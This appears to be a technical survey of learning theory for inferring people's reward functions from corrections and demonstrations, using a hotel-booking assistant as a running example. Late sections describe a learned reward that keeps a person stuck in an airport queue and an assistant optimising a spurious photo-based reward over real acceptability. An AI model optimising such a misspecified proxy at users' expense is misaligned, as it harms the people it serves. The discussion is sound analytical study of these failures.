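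The number of grid candidates grows exponentially with d, so the general method is impractical when there are many features. It is also improper, like the halving algorithm. A different algorithm by Cai and colleagues, from the same year, has regret of order d without either drawback.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reduced the order to √d, which is the best possible. To see why, suppose every coefficient is either 1/√d or −1/√d. In each of the first d rounds, the learner must choose between adding and subtracting one unit of a new feature. It has no information about that feature, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d for each mistake. Its expected regret after d rounds is √d.

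Sakaue's proof gives a regret of at most 2²¹√d for d features, or about 6.6 million for ten features. He didn't try to make the constant small, but with this constant, the bound is smaller than Dewasurendra's only if there are more than about 50 billion features. He released the paper before polishing it because the field was moving quickly. He reports that the proof assistant Lean has verified the main existence result, given some standard theorems.

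Gupta and colleagues soon reached the same order with a different method, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate of the coefficients and cancels earlier adjustments that have become obstructive. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extends this method to many other problems. Its main inequality implies that, with perfect demonstrations and d features, the regret is at most 40⌈√d⌉ when the coefficients and features have length at most 1. For ten features this bound is 160, which is worse than Dewasurendra's 98, but it is the better of the two from 22 features onwards.

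### Assuming a margin

Limiting the regret doesn't limit the number of mistakes. To limit mistakes too, we can assume that in every task the best action's reward exceeds every other action's by at least a fixed margin γ. The perceptron algorithm then has a mistake bound that doesn't depend on the number of features.

The perceptron keeps one estimate for each coefficient, starting at zero, and takes the best action under these estimates. When the person names a better action, the perceptron adds the features of her action to the estimates and subtracts the features of its own.

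The proof scales the target so that its coefficient vector u has length 1. Let w be the vector of estimates, and let D be the largest distance between the features of two actions in the same task. Each correction adds at least γ to the inner product of w and u, because the person's action beats the learner's by at least γ. After M mistakes, the inner product is therefore at least Mγ.

The length of w grows more slowly. The learner chose its action because it was at least as good as the person's under w, so the correction never points in the same direction as w. Each correction therefore adds at most D² to the squared length of w, and after M mistakes the length is at most D√M. Since u has length 1, the inner product cannot exceed the length of w. Therefore Mγ ≤ D√M, which gives

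M ≤ (D/γ)².

With D = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether there are ten features or ten million.

A margin also bounds the number of mistakes in the maximum-price game. If no room costs within £1 of the woman's limit, the adversary can force only six mistakes on a learner that always predicts optimally.

Unlike a tolerance, a margin is an assumption about the tasks. It is often unrealistic, because a long list of hotels usually contains two that the woman likes almost equally. The learner also can't tell from the list whether the margin holds, since that depends on the coefficients it is trying to learn.

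Some problems have a margin automatically. If the features are whole numbers within fixed limits, two actions can differ in only finitely many ways, so for any given target, the smallest nonzero advantage is positive. According to *Tight Regret Bound*, Kitaoka proved in 2026 that an existing algorithm makes finitely many mistakes when the actions have such features, the best action is always unique, and the coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1.

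Even without a margin, a modified perceptron can limit the regret. The algorithm in Sakaue's *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) adds up the corrections as the ordinary perceptron does, but also records their directions in a matrix. Before each choice, it uses this matrix to reduce the effect of corrections in directions where it has already had many. The regret is of order d log T, and each round takes little computation.

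### Putting the candidates in order

A designer can also arrange infinitely many candidates in a numbered list, with the more plausible ones first. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that uses such a list and makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) mistakes when the target is the i-th candidate. They proved the bound for language generation, but point out that it also applies to lists of reward functions.

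The method combines the weight rule with unequal starting weights. The i-th candidate starts with a weight of 1/i², so the weights add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, even though the list is infinite. To keep the computation finite, the learner considers only the first two candidates in round 1, the first four in round 2, the first eight in round 3, and so on.

If the target is the i-th candidate, the learner makes at most log₂ i mistakes before it begins to consider the target. After that, every mistake doubles the target's weight, and the total weight never exceeds π²/6, so the learner can make at most log₂(i²π²/6) more mistakes. The sum of these two numbers is the mistake bound, which is 60 for the millionth candidate and only about ten more for the ten-millionth. But as the numbered blocks of strings showed, on some lists no learner can both achieve such a bound and make its last mistake early.

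The list of candidate maximum prices could start with whole pounds, then amounts with one decimal place, then two, and so on. If the woman's limit is £120, it is among the first 201 candidates, so the assistant makes at most 23 mistakes. If her limit is £120.30, the bound is 33. Each further decimal place raises the bound by about ten.

An adversary can still force any number of mistakes, as shown earlier, but only by choosing a limit far enough down the list. Each candidate has its own finite bound, and no single bound covers them all. The bound also doesn't apply to a limit with infinitely many decimal places, because such a limit isn't on the list. We can't add all such numbers, because there are too many real numbers to arrange in a numbered list.

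A natural way to order reward functions is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each one. At most about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, so the learner makes at most about 3(n + 1) mistakes if the true reward function has a program of n bits. A designer who uses this order is betting that what people want has a short description.

### Neural networks

The same difficulty arises for neural networks, which usually have far more parameters than the examples so far. Even a network with a single real-valued parameter θ can represent every maximum price, by giving a room with price p the reward θ − p. An adversary can therefore force any number of mistakes on a learner whose candidates are the possible values of θ. A finite mistake bound for networks requires further conditions.

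Dewasurendra gives such a bound for the regret of reward functions that ReLU networks can compute. These networks consist of layers of simple units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The conditions are as follows:

- The target is one of the networks in the set.
- The network's inputs, treated as a vector, have length at most R.
- Each of the L layers multiplies the length of its input by at most S.
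- The p parameters, treated as one long vector, have length at most B.
- The network's output stays between 0 and G, with any value outside this range cut off.

If every demonstration is a best possible answer, the learner's regret is at most

G [p (log₂(1 + 4BRS^(L−1)√L/G) + 3) + 2].

The number of parameters multiplies the whole bound, while the other limits appear inside a logarithm. With a million parameters, ten layers, B = 100 and the other limits equal to 1, the regret is at most about 13.3 million. If each layer can double the length of its input, the bound rises to about 22.3 million.

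A learner can lose at most 1 per round in this example, so the bound guarantees nothing about the first 13 million rounds. Dewasurendra also converts the result to the two-phase setting. In that setting, the learner would need about 266 million demonstrations to guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.05 on new tasks.

These numbers are of the same order as the 32 million mistakes that log₂ N allows for a network with a million 32-bit parameters, so treating the parameters as real numbers is not the main obstacle. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and neither accounts for the possibility that training favours some settings over others.

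*Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) also sums over increasingly fine grids. But as Dewasurendra points out, the learner in that setting sees the exact numerical value after every prediction. A person who names a better answer, or only shows a good one, doesn't provide such a number.

Dewasurendra's algorithm uses only demonstrations, but nobody could run it on a network of this size because it would have to keep a weight for every network on the grid, and the number of networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. He presents the bound as a result about how much information the demonstrations contain, not as a practical way to train a network.

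## Noisy feedback and imperfect demonstrators

People press the wrong button, misremember what they asked for, or buy a lunch they don't much like because the queue is shorter. Even if the true reward function is among the candidates, one such error can cause the halving algorithm to eliminate it.

In the hotel example with eight candidates, the woman cares about cost and noise but not about having her own bathroom. On the first trip, the assistant books the nearer room, which is what she wants. But she taps the wrong line on her phone and tells the assistant that she wanted the farther room, which has its own bathroom. The halving algorithm then deletes the four candidates in which privacy doesn't matter, including the target.

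Her next two corrections, about price and noise, are right and leave only the candidate in which all three concerns matter. The next time a private bathroom is the farther room's only advantage, the assistant books that room and she objects. The assistant must then either delete its last candidate and have nothing left to follow, or keep it and repeat the mistake on every such trip. The weight rule for learning from demonstrations has the same flaw, because one bad demonstration permanently sets the target's weight to zero.

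### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm lowers a candidate's weight after a disagreement instead of deleting the candidate. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and in each round the learner does the following:

1. Take the action whose supporters have the greatest total weight.
2. If the person accepts the action, leave the weights as they are.
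3. If she names another action, halve the weight of every candidate that does not rank the named action best.

In the hotel example, the slip leaves the candidates that favour a private bathroom with twice the weight of the others. One correct response about bathrooms makes the weights equal, and a second gives the others more weight. If each trip tests only one concern, the assistant makes at most four mistakes, compared with three if the woman never slips.

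The general proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. The learner took the action with the most weight behind it, so the supporters of the action she names have at most half of the total. All the other candidates lose half their weight. Each correction therefore reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was, and after M corrections it is at most N(3/4)ᴹ. If the best candidate disagrees with the feedback in m rounds, its weight is at least (1/2)ᵐ. This cannot exceed the total, which gives

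M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

With four candidates and m = 100, the bound is 2.41 × 102, or about 246 corrections.

Some of these corrections are wrong, and the woman may overlook some real mistakes. The same formula still bounds the number of real mistakes if m counts all her errors about the target. An overlooked mistake adds one real mistake but doesn't change any weights, while a wrong correction can raise the bound by 2.41.

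The bound is weaker when the feedback contains more errors. If the 100 errors occur over 1,000 trips, the woman is wrong on 10% of the trips and the assistant may be wrong on almost 25%. If she keeps making errors at this rate, m and the bound both grow with the number of trips.

### Gentler penalties and random choices

When errors are common, halving the weights reduces them too much. If the learner reduces them by a fifth instead, the same proof gives a bound of about 225 corrections for the example with m = 100.

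No deterministic learner can reduce the factor in front of m below 2. Suppose one candidate always favours window seats and the other always favours aisle seats. An adversary who knows the algorithm can correct the learner every time by naming the seat it didn't choose. After 200 journeys the learner has had 200 corrections, but one of the candidates disagrees with at most 100 of them.

The learner can do better by choosing at random, giving each action a probability proportional to the weight of its supporters. The adversary must then decide on the feedback without knowing which action was drawn. The learner also has to update its weights in every round, including those in which it chose the named action. With N = 4, m = 100 and a penalty of 15%, the expected number of disagreements with the feedback is at most about 118, a little over half the deterministic bound. In general, a suitable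 penalty keeps the expected number to m plus a term of order √(m log N) + log N, so the factor in front of m gets close to 1 when m is large.

### Random errors in comparisons

Weighted majority makes no assumption about which responses are wrong. Designers of reward models usually do make one, because their data consists of comparisons and people often give different answers to the same comparison. In the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, a person with reward function r prefers option A to option B with probability

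1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two rewards are equal, she chooses each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she chooses A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time.

Under this model every candidate gives every answer some probability, so no answer rules a candidate out. The learner can instead multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gives to her answer. Suppose one candidate puts A ahead of B by 2 and another puts B ahead of A by 2. If she chooses A, the first candidate's weight rises about 7.4-fold relative to the second's. If that choice was a slip, one later choice of B restores the original ratio.

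How many answers the learner needs depends on how far apart the candidates' predictions are. Suppose that the target says she will choose A with probability p, while a wrong candidate says q. Let

ρ = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This number is 1 if p = q, and smaller the more p and q differ. After n independent comparisons of this kind, the chance that the wrong candidate fits her answers at least as well as the target is at most ρⁿ. To see this, take the square root of the ratio between the two candidates' probabilities for all her answers. Its expected value is ρⁿ, and by Markov's inequality the chance that it reaches 1 is no higher than that. With N candidates that all differ from the target by at least this much, the learner finds the target with probability at least 1 − δ after

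ln(N/δ) / ln(1/ρ)

comparisons.

Suppose p is 60% and q is 40%. With a thousand candidates and δ = 0.01, about 560 comparisons are enough. If p is 51% and q is 49%, the same formula gives about 58,000. The number of comparisons still grows with the logarithm of N, but a small difference between candidates can matter far more than the number of candidates.

This is why guarantees for noisy comparisons usually limit the number of samples instead of the number of mistakes. If two candidates are nearly identical, the learner may have to choose between A and B thousands of times before it can tell which is better, and many of those choices may be wrong. No limit that depends only on N can cover every such pair. Each mistake loses little reward, because the rewards of A and B are nearly the same, but the losses can add up. A difference in reward one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as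 many comparisons to detect, so the total loss can be ten times as large.

The model also assumes that errors are independent and become rarer as the difference in reward grows. If a habit always biases the woman's answers in the same direction, collecting more of them doesn't help.

### Learning from a demonstrator who is sometimes wrong

In the canteen, the assistant never hears whether its suggestion was good, and now the woman's own choices may not be the best either. Joshi and colleagues have a softer version of their weight rule for this case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an action's gap under a candidate is again the best available reward minus the action's own. The learner first fixes a step size η between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

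1. For each action, multiply each candidate's weight by the reward that the candidate gives to the action, and add up the results. Take the action with the highest total.
2. Look at the demonstration, and calculate the gaps of the learner's action and of the demonstration under each candidate.
3. Multiply each candidate's weight by (1 + η) to the power of the learner's gap, and by (1 − η) to the power of the demonstration's gap.

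Suppose η is 1/2, the assistant suggests curry and the woman buys salad. One candidate gives pie 1, salad 0.9 and curry 0.4. The gaps from its best dish are 0.6 for curry and 0.1 for salad, so its weight is multiplied by about 1.19. Another candidate gives curry 1 and salad 0.2. Its weight is multiplied by about 0.57, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

As with the hard rule, the total weight never grows. For gaps between 0 and 1, the two factors in step 3 are at most 1 + η × (learner's gap) and 1 − η × (demonstration's gap). The total therefore grows by at most η times the amount by which the demonstration's weighted reward exceeds the learner's. This amount is never positive, because the learner chose the action with the highest weighted reward.

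Let L be the learner's regret under the target, meaning the total of its gaps, and let D be the demonstrator's. The target's weight at the end is (1 + η)^L × (1 − η)^D, and it can't exceed N. Taking logarithms and simplifying, Joshi and colleagues get

L ≤ (1 + 2η) D + (log₂ N)/η.

The proof of this form needs base-2 logarithms and a step size that isn't too close to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues restate the result with a limit of 3/4 on the step size.

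Suppose the woman's lunches fall short of the best by a total of D = 50, and there are a thousand candidates. The best step size is then about 0.32, and the simplified formula gives a bound of about 113. The unsimplified inequality gives about 94. Choosing the best step size requires knowing D in advance, but a step size of 1/2 still gives a bound of about 120.

If these totals are for 1,000 lunches, the woman loses 0.05 per lunch and the assistant at most about 0.11. With a suitable step size, the assistant's excess over her loss is at most 2√(2D log₂ N), a bound that grows with the square root of her loss. Over 100,000 lunches at the same rate, she loses 5,000 and the excess is at most about 630, or 0.006 per lunch. The assistant eventually does almost as well as the woman, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will do better.

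### Invalid strings in language generation

Kleinberg and colleagues apply the soft rule to their problem of generating new strings from one of N languages. The adversary may now show strings that don't belong to the target language. If it shows K of them, a step size of 1/2 limits the generator's mistakes to

2(K + log₂ N).

With eight languages and ten invalid strings, the generator makes at most 26 mistakes. It needs no advance information about how many strings will be invalid or which ones.

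For an infinite numbered list, they combine the soft rule with the unequal starting weights described earlier. With the same step size, they prove that this method makes at most about 2K + 5 log₂ i + 1.4 mistakes if the target is the i-th language. For the fiftieth language, the bound is 29 mistakes plus two for each invalid string. The method for error-free strings has a bound of 17, so the soft rule's bound is higher even with no invalid strings.

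Both results guarantee a finite number of mistakes only if the number of invalid strings is finite. If the adversary keeps adding them at a falling rate, the generator's error rate also falls, but its mistakes may never stop. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a generator in earlier work by Mehrotra and others eventually stops making mistakes even if there are infinitely many invalid strings, as long as they become rare enough. That work gives no logarithmic bound, or anything close to one, on the number of mistakes before then, and nobody knows whether one generator can have both guarantees.

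### Why imperfect demonstrations slow learning down

In the two-phase setting, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of a perfect demonstrator grows with 1/ε, but it can grow with 1/ε² if the demonstrator is imperfect.

Chakraborty and Ma explain the difference with a single question that has two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, and the learner is allowed to fall short of this by ε. A learner that picks each answer with probability 1/2 is right half the time, which isn't enough, so the learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often.

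For ε = 0.05, the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, so the learner has to distinguish a demonstrator who chooses a 60% of the time from one who chooses b 60% of the time. By the formula for noisy comparisons, about 226 demonstrations are enough for 99% confidence. For ε = 0.005, the demonstrator is right 51% of the time, and the formula gives about 23,000. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations. If the demonstrator were perfect, one demonstration would be enough.

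Once the learner has identified the right answer, it is always right, so it does much better than the demonstrator. But it can't learn just enough to be slightly worse than the demonstrator, because being right even 55% of the time requires knowing which answer is more likely.

Let Δ be the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best possible reward. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed is at most of the order

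(log N + log(1/δ)) × (1/ε + Δ/ε²).

If the demonstrator's shortfall is no larger than ε, the second term is no larger than the first and learning is still fast. Otherwise the second term dominates. For a thousand candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the explicit formula gives about 5,000 demonstrations with a perfect demonstrator and about 251,000 with one who is wrong 20% of the time.

The constants in that formula are generous, so the true numbers may be much lower, but the 1/ε² factor is necessary. Chakraborty and Ma prove a lower bound that matches the formula up to constant factors whenever N is at least (1 + Δ/ε)⁴. In the example this threshold is 625, which a list of a thousand candidates exceeds.

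### Giving several answers

Some systems can give several answers to the same task. A programmer can test ten versions of a program and keep one that passes, and the woman can choose between two suggested lunches. The pass@k criterion judges a system by the best of its k answers.

For demonstrators who are always right, Joshi and colleagues extend the hard weight rule to this criterion. A mistake is now a round in which none of the k answers is acceptable. The learner chooses its answers one at a time, each time taking the one with the most support among candidates that accept none of the earlier answers. It then sees one demonstration and sets the weight of a candidate to zero if the candidate rejects that demonstration. If a candidate accepts the demonstration but none of the learner's answers, the learner multiplies that candidate's weight by k + 1 instead of 2.

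The larger factor is safe because the k answers complement each other. Let b be the total weight of the candidates that accept the demonstration but none of the learner's answers. The learner preferred each of its answers to the demonstration. Each answer must therefore have added candidates with a weight of at least b that reject the demonstration. Setting these to zero removes at least kb, and multiplying the neglected candidates by k + 1 adds only kb, so the total weight doesn't grow. The target's weight is (k + 1)ᴹ after M mistakes, which gives

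M ≤ log N / log(k + 1).

With a thousand candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes if it gives one answer per task, six if it gives two and three if it gives nine. No algorithm can improve on this bound in general. Suppose that each of d tasks has k + 1 possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the list contains every combination of right answers. A deterministic learner that gives k answers always leaves one out, and an adversary can make that one the right answer on all d tasks. The list has (k + 1)ᵈ candidates, so the bound is also d.

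### Several answers with an imperfect demonstrator

Joshi and colleagues left open whether extra answers would help as much if the demonstrator was sometimes wrong. Chakraborty and Ma found that extra answers help even more in that case. In their example with two possible answers, a learner allowed to give two answers gives both and is always right. It doesn't need to know which one the demonstrator favours, so it needs no demonstrations.

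With more possible answers than the learner can give, it still has to learn which ones to include. The algorithm of Chakraborty and Ma chooses its k answers in the same way as before but changes the weights more gently. When rewards are simply 0 or 1, the update after each demonstration is as follows:

- If a candidate accepts the demonstration but none of the learner's answers, multiply its weight by 1 + k/4.
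- If a candidate rejects the demonstration but accepts at least one of the learner's answers, multiply its weight by 3/4.
- Leave all other weights unchanged.

The second group weighs at least k times as much as the first, for the same reason as before. The update removes a quarter of the second group's weight and adds k/4 times the first group's weight, so the total weight doesn't grow.

A learner with one answer doesn't have this advantage. The group whose weight it lowers may be no heavier than the group whose weight it raises, so the two changes have to be equally strong. If it multiplies a candidate's weight by 1 + η when it does worse than the demonstrator and by 1 − η when it does better, one round of each multiplies the target's weight by 1 − η². After many such pairs the weight is very small, so the learner can lose many more rounds before the weight reaches the limit of N. With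 two answers, one round of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so the weight rises.

As a result, the rounds in which the learner does worse than the demonstrator can outnumber those in which it does better by at most

ln N / ln(1 + k/4).

For a thousand candidates and two answers, the bound is 17, regardless of the number of rounds or the quality of the demonstrations. For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm replaces each candidate with a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the reward is at least 0.1 or at least 0.2, and keeps a weight for each test. If the thresholds are close enough together, this adds at most 1 to the bound.

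In the two-phase setting, the learner needs at most

(3 ln N / ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations for any k of at least 2. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 900 for two answers and about 480 for ten. Chakraborty and Ma also prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even for perfect demonstrators.

Comparing these 900 demonstrations directly with the 251,000 for a single answer would be misleading, because the learner gets credit for the better of its two answers, while the demonstrator gives only one. Someone also has to pick the better answer. If the user in the two-answer example can't tell a from b and tosses a coin, she gets the right one half the time and would have done better to ask the demonstrator. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an unreliable checker as an open question.

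### Doing well under every candidate at once

The guarantee for a single target allows a failure probability of δ, and a sample that causes failure under one candidate may not do so under another. With a thousand candidates and δ = 0.01, almost every sample could cause failure under some candidate. This doesn't matter to one woman with one target, but it does if the same system serves a thousand people with different targets and the designer wants it to match the demonstrator for all of them.

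Chakraborty and Ma call this stronger requirement robust evaluation. Their algorithm meets it unchanged, but the guarantee needs more demonstrations. To keep the chance of any failure below δ, they limit the chance of failure under each candidate to δ/N. This replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(N/δ), and extra answers don't reduce the new term. In the example, the number of demonstrations rises from about 900 to about 1,300 with two answers, and from about 480 to about 890 with ten.

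The table gives the order of the number of demonstrations needed when the demonstrator may be arbitrarily bad.

| Answers per task | One target | Every candidate at once |
|---|---|---|
| One | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| k, at least two | (log N / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε |

The change from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds under the stronger requirement, but the division by log k does not. Chakraborty and Ma prove that no algorithm can achieve that division in general when ε is small compared with 1/k.

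An exception is a demonstrator whose answer to every task is the best possible under all the candidates at once. The learner can then find such an answer without any demonstrations, by choosing the one with the highest total reward across the candidates.

All these results for several answers rely on the learner choosing answers that complement each other. Language models more often produce several answers by sampling repeatedly from the same distribution, so the answers can all contain the same error. Chakraborty and Ma don't know how many demonstrations a learner needs if its answers have to be independent samples. Their algorithm also has to search all possible answers for the one that adds the most weight, and it is an open question whether an approximate search would preserve the guarantees.

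## When the true reward function is not among the candidates

The eight candidates in the hotel example cover every combination of three concerns: privacy, cost and noise. Suppose the woman, who cares about cost and noise, also has a bad knee and wants to avoid stairs. No candidate includes stairs, so the target is not among them, and the assistant cannot learn it even from perfect feedback.

### Three learners with the same gap

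Suppose her trips repeat in a cycle of four. On each trip, the assistant chooses between a nearer room and a farther one that has one advantage but is otherwise the same.

| Trip in the cycle | Advantage of the farther room | She wants | Candidates that agree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own bathroom | Nearer | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | Lower price | Farther | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | Quiet street | Farther | 4 of 8 |
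| 4 | No stairs | Farther | None |

If the ties go the same way as before, the halving algorithm makes three mistakes and keeps only the candidate with cost and noise. On the fourth trip, that candidate recommends the nearer room, which is up two flights of stairs. The woman objects, so the algorithm deletes its last candidate and has no rule for what to do next. If the trip with the stairs had come first, a single correction would have deleted all eight candidates.

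The weighted majority algorithm also makes three mistakes on the first three trips, after which the candidate with cost and noise has the greatest weight. On the fourth trip all eight candidates are wrong, so the algorithm halves every weight, which leaves their proportions unchanged. From then on, the assistant is right on the first three trips of each cycle and wrong on the fourth. After 400 trips it has made 103 mistakes.

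A Bayesian learner behaves in much the same way but also becomes nearly certain of one candidate. Suppose it assumes that the woman names the room she likes better 90% of the time. Each of the first three trips favours the candidates that agree with her by nine to one. Her choice on the fourth trip has a probability of 10% under every candidate, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. The candidate with cost and noise has a probability of 73% after one cycle, 96% after two and more than 99.99% after five. This candidate fits her choices badly, since it predicts a slip on one trip in ten but she departs from it on one in four. Its probability still rises because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and the other seven fit worse.

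A missing concern can also mislead the learner about the concerns on its list. Suppose rooms without stairs are mostly in modern buildings, where they also have their own bathrooms. The woman keeps choosing these rooms because of her knee, and the assistant becomes confident that she cares about privacy. It may then book her a room with a private bathroom on the fourth floor of an old house.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on machines that learn what people want, discusses this problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He attributes many failures to missing features, meaning aspects of a situation that matter to people but the system doesn't represent. His example is Facebook, which could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

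### Doing nearly as well as the best candidate

Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it doesn't assume that any candidate is right. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) study such guarantees for yes/no questions. Without that assumption, the number of mistakes has no finite limit, so they bound the regret, which here is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best candidate. The weighted majority algorithm did well by this standard in the example. The best candidate was wrong on 100 of the 400 trips and the assistant on 103, so the regret was only three.

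If the learner may choose at random and the right answer doesn't depend on its choice, they prove that the expected regret over T rounds is at most

√(½ T ln N).

For eight candidates this is about 20 mistakes over 400 trips and about 204 over 40,000. The excess per trip falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so in the long run the learner does almost as well as the best candidate.

For an infinite candidate set with Littlestone dimension d, the bound has d ln T in place of ln N. The proof uses a panel of modified copies of Littlestone's optimal algorithm. Each copy reverses the algorithm's answer in its own set of at most d rounds and treats the reversed answer as correct. The original algorithm makes at most d mistakes whichever candidate is right, so for every candidate, some copy gives exactly the same answers as that candidate. The panel has roughly Tᵈ members, and ln Tᵈ is d ln T. With infinitely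 many hotels, one of them bad, the expected regret over 400 trips is at most about 35.

Ben-David and colleagues also give exact constants for the earlier bound on learners that choose at random. If the best candidate makes at most M* mistakes and the learner knows this limit, its expected number of mistakes is at most

M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N.

With M* = 100 and eight candidates, the bound is about 122 mistakes. If the true reward function is among the candidates, M* is zero and the bound falls to ln 8, or about two mistakes.

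Random slips do far less damage than a missing concern, even when they are just as common. Suppose one of the eight candidates is right, but each answer from the woman has a 25% chance of being wrong. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner can limit its expected number of real mistakes to

ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))),

where γ is the chance of a slip. In this case, the limit is about 16 mistakes in total, however many trips she makes. With the stairs, the feedback also disagrees with the best candidate a quarter of the time, but the mistakes never stop.

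### Why the best candidate may be a poor standard

An agnostic guarantee is only as good as the best candidate. All eight candidate reward functions ignore stairs, so even the best one may often send the woman upstairs, and the guarantee allows her assistant to do so slightly more often.

Like a mistake bound, the guarantee ignores how serious each mistake is. Suppose a quiet room is worth 1 point to her and avoiding stairs is worth 20. On nine trips out of ten, she can have a noisy room near the station or a quiet one farther away, both on the ground floor. On the tenth, the quiet room is up the stairs. The candidate that considers only noise is wrong once in ten trips and loses her 19 points. The candidate that ignores both noise and stairs always picks the nearer room, so it is wrong nine times but loses her only 9 points. A learner with low regret follows the first candidate, so she loses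 more than twice as many points. Measuring regret in points would avoid this, but the learner can't calculate it from corrections that only identify the better room.

One can instead compare the learner with the best behaviour under the true reward function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) does this for learners that are penalised for moving away from a reference model, as language models often are in training. The regret bound gains a term proportional to Tζ², where ζ measures how far the candidate set is from the truth. Over 10,000 rounds, Tζ² is 100 for ζ = 0.1 and 1 for ζ = 0.01. A close approximation can therefore be good enough for a long time, but the term grows in every round. The result assumes that noise is rarely extreme. According to the paper, the penalty may fail to protect the learner if some errors in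 the reward are very large.

A missing concern does little harm if it hardly affects the choice among good options. The woman's knee, for example, wouldn't matter if every hotel had a lift. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives such a condition for a language model that learns from an expert it cannot fully reproduce. Some of the expert's preferences, such as a taste for answers of a certain length, have nothing to do with the reward. The model can't represent these preferences, but this matters little if they barely distinguish between the best policies it can learn.

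### A wrong model of the person

Even if the true reward function is among the candidates, the learner can choose the wrong one because it has a wrong model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on what she wants. This happened in one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, where the learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was equally likely to choose any acceptable answer.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural misunderstanding. People often rate a step highly because it leads to something good, and a learner may conclude that they enjoy the step itself. The paper uses an example with three states, which we can picture as a holiday, to prove how badly this can end. A day at home is worth 0, a day in the airport queue −1, and a day at the beach 10. On each day at home, the woman has a 10% chance of getting away to the airport. From the queue she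 can go on to the beach, and from the beach she returns home. If she always moves on when she can, she earns 0.75 a day on average.

Suppose she considers where states lead when she compares them. With unlimited comparisons, the learner assigns 0 to home, 7.5 to the queue and 9.25 to the beach. Under these rewards, the holiday cycle is worth only about 1.4 a day, while staying in the queue is worth 7.5, so the learner keeps her in the queue forever, at a true reward of −1 a day. With a 10% chance of getting away, the same thing happens whenever the beach is worth more than about 1.12.

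Strong optimisation can make a small misunderstanding more harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted average of the chance that an answer is acceptable and a spurious feature that people reward in comparisons but that doesn't matter in use. Suppose the spurious feature is flattering photographs, which get a fifth of the weight. A room with a 90% chance of being acceptable and a photograph score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.76. A room with a 75% chance and a perfect photograph score gets 0.80, so the assistant books the second room. The paper gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the true rate of acceptable answers, although the reward had seemed predictive in the training data.

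### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the learned reward. This matters because no model of human behaviour is perfect.

In one of their examples, actions are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the woman uses a slider to tell the assistant how comfortable a room to book, from cheapest to most luxurious. Her taste is a number on the same scale, and the assistant assumes that she usually sets the slider near it. She sets it to 0.9, so the assistant concludes that she likes comfort. Now suppose that people with extremely cheap tastes are a billion times more likely than the assistant thinks to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, even they rarely choose it, so the assistant's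 model still describes everyone almost perfectly. But her setting falls in that interval, which makes it overwhelming evidence of a cheap taste, and the assistant has concluded the opposite.

The theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. In every case, the true model can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues don't expect this in practice, because someone would have to design the difference between the two models around the exact actions in the data.

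They also prove a bound on the error in the reward under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further cannot make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the human model, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

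Large constants can make such bounds weak. Hong and colleagues also bound the error in the model when a person misjudges how her actions affect the world. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts 10% less than the one before), the bound is 1,000 times the size of her misjudgement. A misjudgement of 0.01 allows a model error of 10, so the bound rules out very little.

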